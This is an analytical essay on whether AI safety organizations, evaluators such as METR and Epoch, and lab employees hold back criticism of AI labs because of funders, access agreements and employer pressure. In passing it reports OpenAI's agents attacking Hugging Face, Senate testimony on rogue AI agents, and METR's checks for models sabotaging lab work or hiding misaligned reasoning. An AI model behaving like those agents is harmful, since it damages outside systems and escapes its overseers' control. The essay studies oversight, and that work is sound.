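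The other two costs were social. People in the field called groups that criticized labs or campaigned in public "unilateralist" or "not serious". Akash accepted that some of these doubts were genuine, but he suspected people exaggerated them when a group openly criticized labs. He also thought the field rewards people for "good judgment", a quality so subjective that people become afraid to contradict mainstream opinion. This pressure is closer to the conformity Penney describes than to fear of a lab.

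Akash said he had become better at criticizing labs after spending more time with people in London and Washington, who had fewer ties to the labs. He added that moving to the San Francisco Bay Area might have had a similar effect in reverse if he had started in London or Washington. He didn't say that he had ever withheld a particular criticism.

He also listed people and organizations he admired for criticizing labs anyway. One was Jan Leike, who publicly criticized OpenAI when he resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. So criticizing one lab doesn't always rule out a job at another, and a competitor may welcome the critic.

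The person who ran AI Lab Watch, a website that rated labs on their safety practices, replied to Akash. He agreed that people often keep quiet because they are "worried about negative effects on them, their org, or people associated with them". But he said senior people in AI safety had been overwhelmingly positive about his site, though those who disliked it might not have told him. He believed that Open Philanthropy liked good criticism of labs. He thought that most of the complaints about Conjecture, an outspoken group, were legitimate and had little to do with its criticism of labs. He preferred the word "evaluation" to "criticism", because criticism isn't automatically good.

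Akash answered that AI Lab Watch had perhaps been welcome because it didn't threaten the labs, least of all Anthropic, which had the best rating. He also thought that criticizing labs had become less taboo over the past year, and that people took detailed scorecards better than attacks on a whole strategy. The first explanation is plausible, because a good reception for mild criticism doesn't show how people would receive severe criticism. But it could be used to dismiss almost any good reception as a sign that the criticism was harmless, while attacks on critics would still count as evidence of a penalty.

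### Afraid of a funder

Akash discussed labs and funders together, but a group may fear only one of them. An organization that needs nothing from any lab might still soften its criticism of one if its main funder has friends there.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommends grants to donors. Its largest donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei. Critics also point out that Moskovitz has invested in Anthropic.

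Unease about funders predates the argument about labs. In 2023, a researcher in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and supports much AI safety work, wrote that funders made him nervous even though he had made grants himself and knew many of them personally. He wrote that people who know them less well may feel that annoying one funder would shut them out of nearly every senior job in the movement for life. He thought that the people with the most useful criticisms mostly stayed quiet, while the loudest critics had less to lose and usually knew less.

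He also asked whether an honest criticism of a friendly manager is worth a roughly 3% chance of resentment. By the rule in the earlier decision example, a 3% risk justifies silence only if the loss would be more than 33 times the benefit of speaking. An awkward month at work would hardly be that bad, but a lifetime ban might be. His two remarks are therefore consistent, since people may stay silent over a small risk if they believe the penalty would last for the rest of their career.

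Others disagreed with him. One person who read his draft didn't think discomfort was a problem at all. After publication, a blogger who criticizes effective altruism wrote that the movement kept inviting him to speak at its events and that its members were more open to criticism than those of many other communities he belonged to, though he admitted that he had been frightened at times. Another commenter warned that funders may hear friendly disagreement from people who feel safe and wrongly conclude that everyone feels safe.

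Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, made the most detailed accusation in late 2024. He claimed that Open Philanthropy wanted grantees who would not embarrass it or Moskovitz, but that it never said so because doing so would damage its reputation. Grantees who failed to pick up on this, he said, would get less and less money, or none.

His claim about criticism of labs was narrower. He thought Open Philanthropy no longer minded people criticizing OpenAI, because their relationship had broken down after OpenAI's board tried to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, in 2023, leaving no goodwill to protect. He thought criticizing Anthropic was still slightly risky, especially for someone who said that the company was harmful or ought to stop, but that mixing praise with criticism was fine. He added that Open Philanthropy had become more reasonable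 about labs, and that its concern for its reputation did more harm in other areas. His account therefore only weakly supports the claim that funders were silencing critics of labs in 2024, though it suggests that they had done so earlier.

Habryka was not a neutral witness, since Lightcone had lost Open Philanthropy's support and he was competing for other donors' money. He called parts of his account speculation and said he was more likely to be wrong than usual. He wrote that several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed to him that working in certain areas could cost an organization all its funding, but he felt uncomfortable identifying groups he had heard about privately. He did name FAR AI, a research nonprofit. He had the impression that it was unhappy because Open Philanthropy had pushed it to do less research and more recruitment and training. That is pressure from a funder, but it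 doesn't involve criticism of labs, and FAR AI did not give this account itself.

Habryka was replying to a post that accused Open Philanthropy of being untrustworthy on AI safety. The person who wrote it later said that he had almost kept quiet for fear of social repercussions, but published because he thought others might be doing the same. He put the chance that the post would be valuable at about 25%. Afterwards he stayed away from the site for three days, anxious that people would be angry. Several well-known commenters agreed with him. It is rare for someone who describes such a fear to have spoken anyway and seen whether it was justified, although he feared people's anger, not the loss of a grant.

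Habryka repeated his complaint in May 2025 on a podcast, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. He claimed that from about mid-2023 or early 2024 a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts regretted that the episode was "pretty one sided". Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end. One reader of the transcript called it a "self-indulgent whinge" and recommended complaining in private. That reaction didn't come from the funder, but it might still discourage people who depend on a funder from criticizing it publicly.

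### What the funder's staff replied

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, gave the first detailed answer to Habryka on 14 November 2024 in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (lukeprog, 2024). He had an interest in defending Open Philanthropy's record, but he also knew why it turned grants down, while Habryka mostly had to guess.

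Muehlhauser wrote that most guesses about why Open Philanthropy had rejected someone were wrong. He said it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental questions, including whether AI poses a catastrophic risk at all. He thought the labs were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions, and wrote that several grantees regularly criticized them in official communications, adding, "I think this happens too infrequently." He agreed with Akash that there was too little criticism of labs, but denied that Open Philanthropy, his employer, was the cause.

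A forum user asked for examples, and in January 2025 Muehlhauser posted 32 that a colleague had collected, calling them a "convenience sample". Habryka questioned some of them, and Muehlhauser withdrew two that came from journalists because Open Philanthropy had never funded their publication. Of the remaining 30, 27 were posts on X, six of them by Adam Gleave, the head of FAR AI. The other three were an index that graded labs on safety, with several grantees among the graders, an open letter that several grantees had signed, and a critical review of some Anthropic research.

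These examples show that grantees don't automatically lose funding for criticizing a lab. They are weaker evidence for what Muehlhauser had written about official communications, because nearly all came from personal accounts. A director may post harsh criticism there and leave it out of the organization's next report. The examples also don't show how many people wrote similar posts and deleted them.

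Muehlhauser confirmed part of Habryka's story, that Good Ventures had indicated it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy work. But he said this was far from Habryka's claim that it would fund nothing even slightly right of center, and that he regularly recommended such work to other donors. He described the limits as fuzzy and gave no list when asked for one. Applicants would therefore have to guess where the limits were, as Habryka had complained, though the limits concerned politics and not criticism of labs.

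A grant rejection can also have an ordinary explanation. Favaloro, who made grants for technical AI safety research at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its work and that they were hard to hire. He had also found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. An organization that criticizes a lab and then waits months for a decision could easily blame the delay on its criticism when the grantmaker is just overworked.

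Moskovitz objected to treating Open Philanthropy as having a single opinion. He wrote that many of its staff disagreed with him about the areas he had stopped funding, and that as far as he knew nobody had been fired over it. In another exchange he complained that people reduced his reasons to public relations, when he had also cited the costs to the wider movement and the effort of defending every grant. He then announced that he would stop commenting because he felt that people couldn't hear him correctly. Like some grantees, he had found that speaking openly wasn't worth the trouble, and his silence left grantees with even less information about what he wanted.

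Muehlhauser also rejected a broader charge of self-censorship. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, had suggested that people in effective altruism describe the danger more mildly because of what they can say "in polite company". Muehlhauser answered that he had thought since 2010 that building such AI under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone, but that he was less confident than Yudkowsky about poorly understood technologies. A second commenter thought people were instead under pressure to pretend to take the worry seriously when they secretly found it absurd. A third, who is sceptical of some of the main arguments, said people had mostly ignored his views but hadn't censored them.

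They were arguing about how dangerous AI is, not how labs behave, but the exchange shows how easily each side mistakes the other's opinion for cowardice. People who are certain that a criticism is correct tend to assume that anyone who doesn't make it is afraid to.

### Donations from lab employees

By 2026, the worry had shifted from one billionaire's foundation to a lab's employees. That spring, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that Anthropic's employees could become the main source of money for the organizations meant to oversee the company. Anthropic was worth $380 billion in February 2026, its founders had pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, and a $6 billion share sale was about to let employees sell some of their shares. The essay took some of this from an AI-generated summary of a news article, so the figures should be treated with some caution.

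The essay argues that Anthropic employees would give to organizations they find sensible, and would tend to find an organization sensible if its work is compatible with Anthropic's continued operation. A group that wants to stop frontier AI development would therefore receive little. The essay doesn't accuse anyone of insincerity, and this could happen without anyone withholding their views. Egeland and Pelopidas found similar filtering in nuclear policy. The essay also argues that once an organization depends on this money, it becomes less able to say that Anthropic should be constrained, even while Anthropic behaves well and the organization has no wish to say so.

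The writer made predictions for the following five years so that others could check the argument. The writer predicted that money from Anthropic shares would make up more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits, and that organizations that had called for binding limits on AI development would grow more slowly than the rest. The writer also expected METR's budget to grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR found large government or other non-industry support. The writer would accept being wrong if most of the money came from outside the industry and organizations' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

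METR's commitments of about $71 million in six months, reported in August 2026, suggest that an evaluator can raise a lot of money while refusing donations from lab employees. They don't disprove the third prediction, which allows for such support and compares METR with other evaluators. The essay also says that governments and older foundations were giving more to AI safety, and that its writer didn't know the main funders' rules on conflicts of interest.

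This is still a forecast, and nobody in the discussion described an organization that had softened a report to please a donor from Anthropic. One commenter thought the more important selection happens earlier, when Anthropic hires people who already believe in its approach. If so, their donations would reflect opinions they held before they had any shares, and a rule against accepting their money would remove only part of the effect.

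### What lab employees say about speaking in public

Lab employees face a different problem from outside organizations, because they have a manager, a contract and usually a media policy. In 2025, LessWrong users debated whether safety researchers at labs should publicly say that the race to build superhuman AI ought to stop. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind explained why he was cautious and advised readers to assume that anyone who speaks to a large audience on behalf of a big company isn't fully speaking their mind.

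He expected the penalties to be mild at first. An employee who said something inflammatory on a podcast would probably lose permission to do interviews. They might be fired only if they repeatedly ignored instructions, and he thought a lab would be unwise to create a martyr. But he worried that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as radical troublemakers and stop listening to them.

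He mentioned in passing that podcasts have a similar problem. Labs' communications departments often demand the right to edit an interview, and the hosts agree partly because they want to interview other employees of that lab later. Few insiders have described an outside organization, rather than a person, adjusting to a lab to keep its access.

His reasons for staying quiet were mixed. He wasn't convinced that a worldwide ban was the best policy, so his silence was partly disagreement. He also thought a memo inside the company would achieve more than a public statement, which is strategic restraint. His worry about how managers would react is harder to classify. If he would have spoken out without that worry, it is fear of a penalty, although the safety team's influence would suffer more than he would. He admitted that people who heard a recent interview with him might have drawn some wrong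 conclusions.

His main opponent, who had written a book calling for a worldwide halt, thought a passing remark should be enough, such as saying at the start of an interview that the situation is crazy and that stopping would be better. He argued that if a lab responded by withdrawing a researcher's permission to speak, the researcher was helping to make the lab look responsible and should leave. He added that at least one researcher at Anthropic apparently said such things and kept his job. The DeepMind researcher thought his opponent was reading too much into ordinary corporate behaviour, and that the press staff who decide these things aren't supposed to judge how dangerous AI is.

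A former employee of both OpenAI and DeepMind sided with the opponent. He had felt "a vague miasma of fear around talking publicly" at OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, at DeepMind. In hindsight, he often couldn't identify anything concrete he should have been afraid of. Even during a period when he didn't mind whether he stayed at OpenAI, he was scared of making people angry enough to fire him. He suggested looking for things to say that a lab could punish only by visibly behaving unjustly, so that even the punishment would help his cause.

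This is the most direct confession in the debate, but it doesn't fit the decision example well. Someone who doesn't care about losing his job has an L close to zero and should speak freely whatever the chance of a penalty. Penney's account, in which people avoid whatever seems out of place, explains his silence better. But his worries may also have been more reasonable than he remembers, since OpenAI had dismissed a safety researcher in disputed circumstances in 2024.

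In October 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, commented on interviews that Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had recorded with current and former lab employees about whether AI might destroy humanity. He wrote that, as usual, most of the people interviewed had already left. He attributed this mainly to cultural pressure on current staff and sometimes to a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. He cited these constraints as evidence against the theory that labs talk about extinction as marketing, since a company that wanted such publicity wouldn't discourage its employees from providing it.

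Mowshowitz doesn't work at a lab, so his explanation is second-hand. Another explanation is that the employees who worry most are more likely to resign, so a group of worried people would include many former employees even if every lab let its staff say anything. Mowshowitz himself began with Robert O'Callahan, an engineer who had just left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. O'Callahan wrote that he enjoyed the work and loved the people but thought AI was progressing too fast. He didn't complain that Google had silenced him.

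The same newsletter reported that the heads of METR and Apollo Research testified at a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents. Senators brought up that July's attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. So two evaluators that work with labs were willing to discuss a lab's worst incident under public questioning. But they risked less than an evaluator that reveals an unknown problem, because OpenAI had already published its own report on the attack.

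### First-hand and second-hand accounts

The accounts can be sorted by whose silence each person was describing:

| Account | Speaker's position | Whose silence | Afraid of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akash, 2024 | Took part in AI safety debates | Other people's | Labs, funders and peers |
| Author of AI Lab Watch, 2024 | Rated labs publicly | Other people's | Effects on themselves or their organization |
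| Habryka, 2024 and 2025 | Ran a group that had lost its grant | Grantees' | A funder |
| Critic of Open Philanthropy, 2024 | Posted the criticism that Habryka answered | Nearly his own | Other people's anger |
| DeepMind researcher, 2025 | Employee | His own, in part | His employer's managers |
| Former OpenAI employee, 2025 | Free to speak | His own, in the past | His employer |
| Mowshowitz, 2026 | Independent writer | Lab employees' | Their employers |

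The people who described their own silence were speaking as individuals, and they feared an employer or other members of their community. Most of those who described organizations were talking about someone else's. None of them named an organization that admits to removing a particular criticism to keep a lab's goodwill. Barnes acknowledged that METR isn't immune from conflicting incentives but didn't describe anything it had left out.

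The accounts are also less independent than they look. Many of these people read the same forums and answered each other, and several refer to the same few grant decisions. If five of them heard a story from one disappointed grantee, their accounts are evidence of only one case. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter article, also relays a secondhand claim, reporting that an analysis of evaluators identified the constraint that "critical findings could jeopardize future access". This is a reasonable inference because access is voluntary, but it isn't an instance of anyone losing access or holding back.

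However, the lack of a confession is almost no evidence that organizations don't censor themselves, because an evaluator that admitted deleting a paragraph to please a lab would lose the trust of its readers and probably of the lab. Suppose someone thinks self-censorship is equally likely to be common or rare among evaluators, and that the chance of a public confession by now is 10% if it is common and 2% if it is rare. The lack of a confession should then lower their estimate that self-censorship is common only from 50% to about 48%.

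The nuclear-policy analysts admitted more, probably because they were talking privately to researchers who weren't asking them to accuse anyone. The closest equivalent in AI safety would be confidential interviews with former employees of evaluation organizations, who know what was in the drafts and no longer need the lab's models. They might have grievances, so to reduce bias an interviewer could ask for the deleted sentence and the date, then ask a second person who had seen the draft why it was removed.

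## Agreements, funding rules and policies of AI evaluators

An interviewer who obtained a deleted sentence would still need to know whether a contract had prohibited it. Labs and evaluators have published parts of their agreements and some of their rules on money and confidentiality, so outsiders can roughly work out when a contract explains an evaluator's silence.

### What OpenAI asks its testers to sign

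OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of the company's contracts with organizations that test its models before release. Testers may publish research based on their work if the publication is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information without OpenAI's written permission, and has OpenAI's prior written approval.

The definition of confidential information is broad. It covers whatever a tester learns about OpenAI's products and research, the outputs of models not yet available to the public, the tester's own work for OpenAI, and the terms of the agreement itself. It excludes anything already public or that the tester knew beforehand. Under one of the excerpts, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

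Suppose the evaluator in the ten-day example had signed these terms. The evaluator learned about the shortened testing from the lab's files, so it couldn't mention it without permission. If a newspaper had reported the figure first, the contract would no longer explain the omission. Under the excerpt with the time limit, the evaluator could probably publish the figure two years later anyway. If it still said nothing, the reason would have to be something else, though by then the evaluator might just think nobody cared.

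An evaluator whose contract restricts what it can publish can ask the lab for permission. If the lab refuses, the contract is the reason for the evaluator's silence. But if the evaluator never asks, because it expects a refusal or doesn't want to seem difficult, it is censoring itself, even though the contract would have justified the same silence. Outsiders would rarely learn whether it had asked.

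OpenAI says that it reviews texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the approval clause it published puts no limit on the grounds for refusal. Confidentiality is a fairly narrow ground, since it depends on whether information came from the lab's files. Accuracy is easier to dispute. If an evaluator wrote that ten days was too short to find dangerous abilities, a lab that disagreed could call this inaccurate. The informal understanding that METR described in June 2026 covered only confidentiality and intellectual property.

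Labs do have good reasons to check these texts. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what a lab may need to keep private, including a model's architecture, its training methods and the details of its safeguards. Competitors could use information about the architecture and training methods, and details of the safeguards could help people get around them. An evaluator's staff may not realize that their draft reveals such information.

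The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has published a report on how its members use outside assessors. The Forum expects assessors to follow confidentiality agreements and recommends giving them only the information they need. The report has no rule on who may review a text before publication, or on what grounds, and leaves protocols for sharing findings to later work. The Forum presents the report as a description of current practice, not a standard.

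The Forum also describes assessors who work as an extension of a lab's own team, mainly by designing tests for the lab's internal use. An assessor in that role could find a serious problem and publish nothing, even if it did not fear the lab and had signed no gag clause, because nobody had hired it to publish.

### How METR's terms changed

In its first pilots, METR had limited access to models and no right to publish. It tested early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, and it couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further) to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. The public knew about these limits because OpenAI described them when it released GPT-4.

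Since then, METR has gained both access and room to publish:

| Date | Work | What METR could publish |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pilots on GPT-4 and Claude | Nothing without the labs' agreement |
| August 2025 | Evaluation of GPT-5 | A report, after OpenAI's review and some redactions |
| October 2025 | Review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI | Its opinion, including on Anthropic's planned redactions |
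| June 2026 | Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | A report that OpenAI's communications and legal team approved |
| October 2026 | Employee-like access at Anthropic | Its own risk assessments |

METR lists no evaluation in partnership with a developer between March 2023 and August 2024. The gap could easily have an ordinary explanation, since labs were rebuilding their systems and changing the staff who dealt with METR, and keeping an unreleased model running for outsiders takes work. It therefore doesn't show that a lab was penalizing METR for annoying it.

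METR researcher Lucas Sato listed on LessWrong what METR had redacted from its GPT-5 report: some details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI. He said that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions or tone.

The checklist is probably the most important omission, because METR's conclusions partly depended on it. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, METR published a summary of similar assurances. For example, OpenAI had said that it put no direct pressure on the model in training to hide misaligned reasoning. METR wrote that it had not verified these statements and was assuming they were true, so readers could see that its verdict of low risk relied partly on OpenAI's word.

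The same report did not cover whether the model might sabotage work inside the lab, which METR had covered for GPT-5. METR said it had been hard to decide which kinds of sabotage to include, and that a convincing assessment might need much closer collaboration with the developer. This explanation is plausible, and it tells readers not to take the omission as approval. An evaluator afraid of a quarrel with the developer could give the same explanation, but readers would still know what the report had left out.

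Nothing suggests that METR changed its conclusions because of OpenAI's reviews. But a writer who expects an objection can leave a sentence out before the reviewer sees the draft, as Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions predicts.

In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR tried to mark where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence, but said it had not judged whether Anthropic was right to keep that evidence out of the public report. METR had made a similar judgment in its October 2025 review, because Anthropic had shown it the text it planned to redact. An evaluator can therefore vouch for a lab's omissions, but so far this has happened when the lab wanted it.

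The largest change came in October 2026, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and to be financially and operationally independent of it. Operational independence can only be a matter of degree, since METR can't do these assessments without Anthropic's cooperation.

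This kind of access gives METR more to report, but also more secrets to keep and more to lose if the arrangement ends. In the decision example, L, the value of the access, rises. The benefit of publishing may also rise, because an evaluator inside the company can find more serious problems, so the net effect on METR's frankness is hard to predict.

OpenAI made a similar pledge in September, when Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-level access, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. On 16 November, he reports, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. He was pleased with the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of what Altman had promised. The promise was a public statement, not a contract, so an evaluator offered less could only accept, refuse or complain.

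### What METR keeps out of view

METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". According to METR, the levels apply to unreleased models, its relationships with labs, its policy work and its funding. Only the researchers directly involved know the most restricted information, which includes what an unreleased model can do, when METR is evaluating it, and which lab made it. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and by default they call its maker "playful-panda lab" even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is.

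A lab that shares an unreleased model has good reason to want these restrictions, but they prevent outsiders from counting the evaluations that METR began and never published. Most METR staff wouldn't know about those evaluations either, because only the people working on an evaluation can see the model's answers. A colleague from another team couldn't ask why the report didn't mention the ten days, because they would have no way of knowing about them.

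METR also logs slips and near misses, and it praises staff who handle secrets carefully. These habits are sensible for an organization that must not leak, but they could encourage the conformity Penney describes. A new employee gets quick feedback about saying too much, while saying too little is much harder to notice.

### Money from lab employees

METR has also changed its rules on donations. Barnes wrote that METR was not immune from conflicting incentives, and gave as one example that it would accept money from individual lab employees. Among other conditions, the donor could not be a senior decision-maker, and such donations had to make up less than half of METR's funding. That limit is generous, since applied to the $71 million in commitments that METR reported in August 2026, it would have allowed lab employees to provide up to about $35 million.

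By August 2026, METR had posted its current ban on donations from AI lab employees on the fundraising site Every.org. The ban also covers gifts made at an employee's direction, so an employee cannot avoid it by asking a foundation or a friend to give the money instead.

METR also has a written conflict-of-interest policy. By its own summary, METR commits to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing any that remain in the reports they affect. By mid-November 2026, it was also directing readers to a statement of its current principles for working with AI companies. Disclosure in each report is more useful than a general policy because readers of a report want to know about the people who wrote it.

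### FrontierMath and a funder nobody could name

Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI kept the relationship itself secret. In November 2024, Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished problems it had commissioned from mathematicians to test AI models. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, far more than any earlier model. Around the same time, Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support for the project in a revised version of its paper. In January 2025, a LessWrong user complained that Epoch had not told the mathematicians about OpenAI's support.

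Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3. He called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors earlier. Epoch had told only some contributors that a lab was providing money, and had not told them which lab. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on them.

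On this account, Epoch did not name OpenAI before December because its contract barred it from doing so, and its silence need not have come from fear of a penalty. The contract is a weaker explanation for why Epoch told only some mathematicians that an unnamed lab was paying, since it could presumably have told them all. It also doesn't explain why contributors had to read the news in a revised paper, although carelessness explains that at least as well as fear does.

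Besiroglu's remark about negotiating harder matters more for the general question. An organization that wants a lab's money or models may agree to a gag clause because it doesn't want to risk the deal. It can then truthfully say that it is silent only because it is honoring the contract, even though the lab got the clause partly because the organization depended on the lab.

Usually the lab has something to protect, but with the mathematics questions the evaluator did. Bucknall and colleagues argue that current arrangements neglect evaluators' privacy. A lab that sees the questions could train on them, and the scores would then be a poor measure of how well the model reasons. Even an evaluator who doesn't hand over the questions must trust the lab not to keep them if the model is tested through the lab's servers. OpenAI says it provides testing without data retention where needed, which is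 one more thing an evaluator has to ask for.

### Which fears the rules reduce

An evaluator that refuses payment need not fear losing a fee, but it is unclear what counts as payment. OpenAI counts free model use as compensation, along with direct payment, and says it never makes either depend on the results. By that definition METR accepts compensation, although it describes its risk assessments as uncompensated. If METR bought its own tokens, it would no longer be compensated in this way, but the fear of losing early access would remain.

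Evaluators that turn down lab money need other funders. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay evaluators and how they would support themselves. Donors can also have ties to labs. METR bans donations from employees of AI companies, but a donor can own shares in a lab without working there. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a similar objection to AEF-1, an independence standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators. It argues that the standard allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies and that its employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.

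Publication rights address the fear that a lab will block a report. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to labs. It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to be open about their methods, findings, the access they had and the broader terms of the evaluation. Being open about the terms would be a real change from OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts, which made them confidential.

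Giving evaluators full editorial control might make self-censorship more likely in one respect. A lab that has approved a report can hardly punish the evaluator for publishing it. A lab with no say over the text can respond to an unwelcome report only by being less helpful next time, and an evaluator that knows this may soften the report itself. I would still expect readers to be better off, because an evaluator with editorial control can at least risk publishing findings the lab dislikes. But any remaining omissions would be the evaluator's choice rather than a contract requirement, and they would be harder to detect.

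Working with several labs reduces how much an organization can lose by criticizing one of them. In the earlier decision example, publishing a criticism worth 2 carried a 20% chance of losing access worth 40, an expected loss of 8. If that access is spread evenly over five labs, the organization risks only the 8 it gets from the lab it criticizes, so its expected loss is 1.6 and it publishes.

METR says it has worked with five companies to pilot risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. But the twelve model evaluations that METR lists as partnerships all concern models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The number of published evaluations is a crude measure of the value of access, but it suggests that METR's partnerships are more concentrated than a list of five partners implies. In the example, if two labs account for nearly all the value, the organization has 20 at stake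 with each, its expected loss is 4, and it self-censors again. Having several partners also helps only if labs don't react to how an evaluator treats their competitors.

A legal duty to admit evaluators would go further, because a lab could no longer refuse all of them. In the United States the arrangements were still voluntary in autumn 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that the lack of uniform rules left evaluators in "a lopsided power dynamic" with the companies they assess. People in the field have suggested a simple version of the duty, which would require labs to let at least one outside evaluator use any model that ten people at the lab can use.

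If the law guaranteed access worth 35 of the 40, only 5 would depend on goodwill. An organization that fears a 20% chance of a penalty would then expect to lose 1 by publishing, half of what it would gain. The remaining 5 would be things that are hard to write into a law, such as quick answers from staff or help when the model stops working. The simple version of the law would also not help an evaluator who wants to know how many days the lab spent on testing, because it covers models and not files.

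Much would depend on who picks the evaluator. If a lab must admit an evaluator but may choose among qualified organizations, it could legally replace a harsh critic with a milder one. Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 cannot address how the hope of future access shapes a current evaluation. A regulator could instead assign evaluators or rotate them on a fixed schedule. Evaluators would then have less reason to please labs but some reason to please the regulator.

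## Case reports: what happened to organizations that criticized AI labs

A law that guarantees access would matter most if labs cut off their critics. In a clear case, an evaluator with access would criticize the lab in public and lose access for that reason. None of the cases below fits, but they are only the better-known episodes, and a systematic search might find others. Confidentiality rules like METR's may also hide some cases.

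Labs have done unpleasant things to critics, but mostly to critics who weren't evaluators.

### Subpoenas and suspended accounts

In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from several nonprofits that had criticized it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of them, the AI policy group Encode, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home, and he accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in court and that OpenAI had reason to ask who was funding it.

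The groups OpenAI subpoenaed didn't depend on it for models or tokens, so having no ties to a lab doesn't make a critic completely safe. But OpenAI suspected these groups of helping its opponent in court, which gave it a reason to subpoena them that doesn't apply to evaluators.

Some AI companies have suspended the accounts of independent researchers who tested their models, according to a March 2024 open letter by Shayne Longpre and other researchers. The letter asked companies for a legal "safe harbour", a promise not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts. A company can suspend testers for what they typed, before they have published anything, because someone checking whether a model will give dangerous instructions looks much like someone who wants them. The suspensions are therefore better evidence that testing models is risky than that criticizing companies is.

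The programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in late 2026 help only the evaluators the labs chose, so they don't protect the independent testers the letter was about.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after a leak inquiry described in *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times. On 1 September, the news site The Information had claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning.

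OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, of being the leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of those chats were set to delete themselves. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and the three deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

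OpenAI's research leaders defended firing the three safety researchers in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that the researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

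The researchers describe their firings differently. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR while METR investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organizations. Wang said she was told that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email, though she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access to it. OpenAI's spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes it harder to tell what the company objected to.

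Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fired the three researchers for their criticism. The leak gave OpenAI a motive unrelated to dissent, and its investigators also questioned other employees. But the three received different reasons and no written explanation, and all had publicly criticized OpenAI or the pace of AI development. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes Wang as saying that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development. She guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier labs. Signing presumably wasn't enough to get someone fired, or many more people would have lost their jobs.

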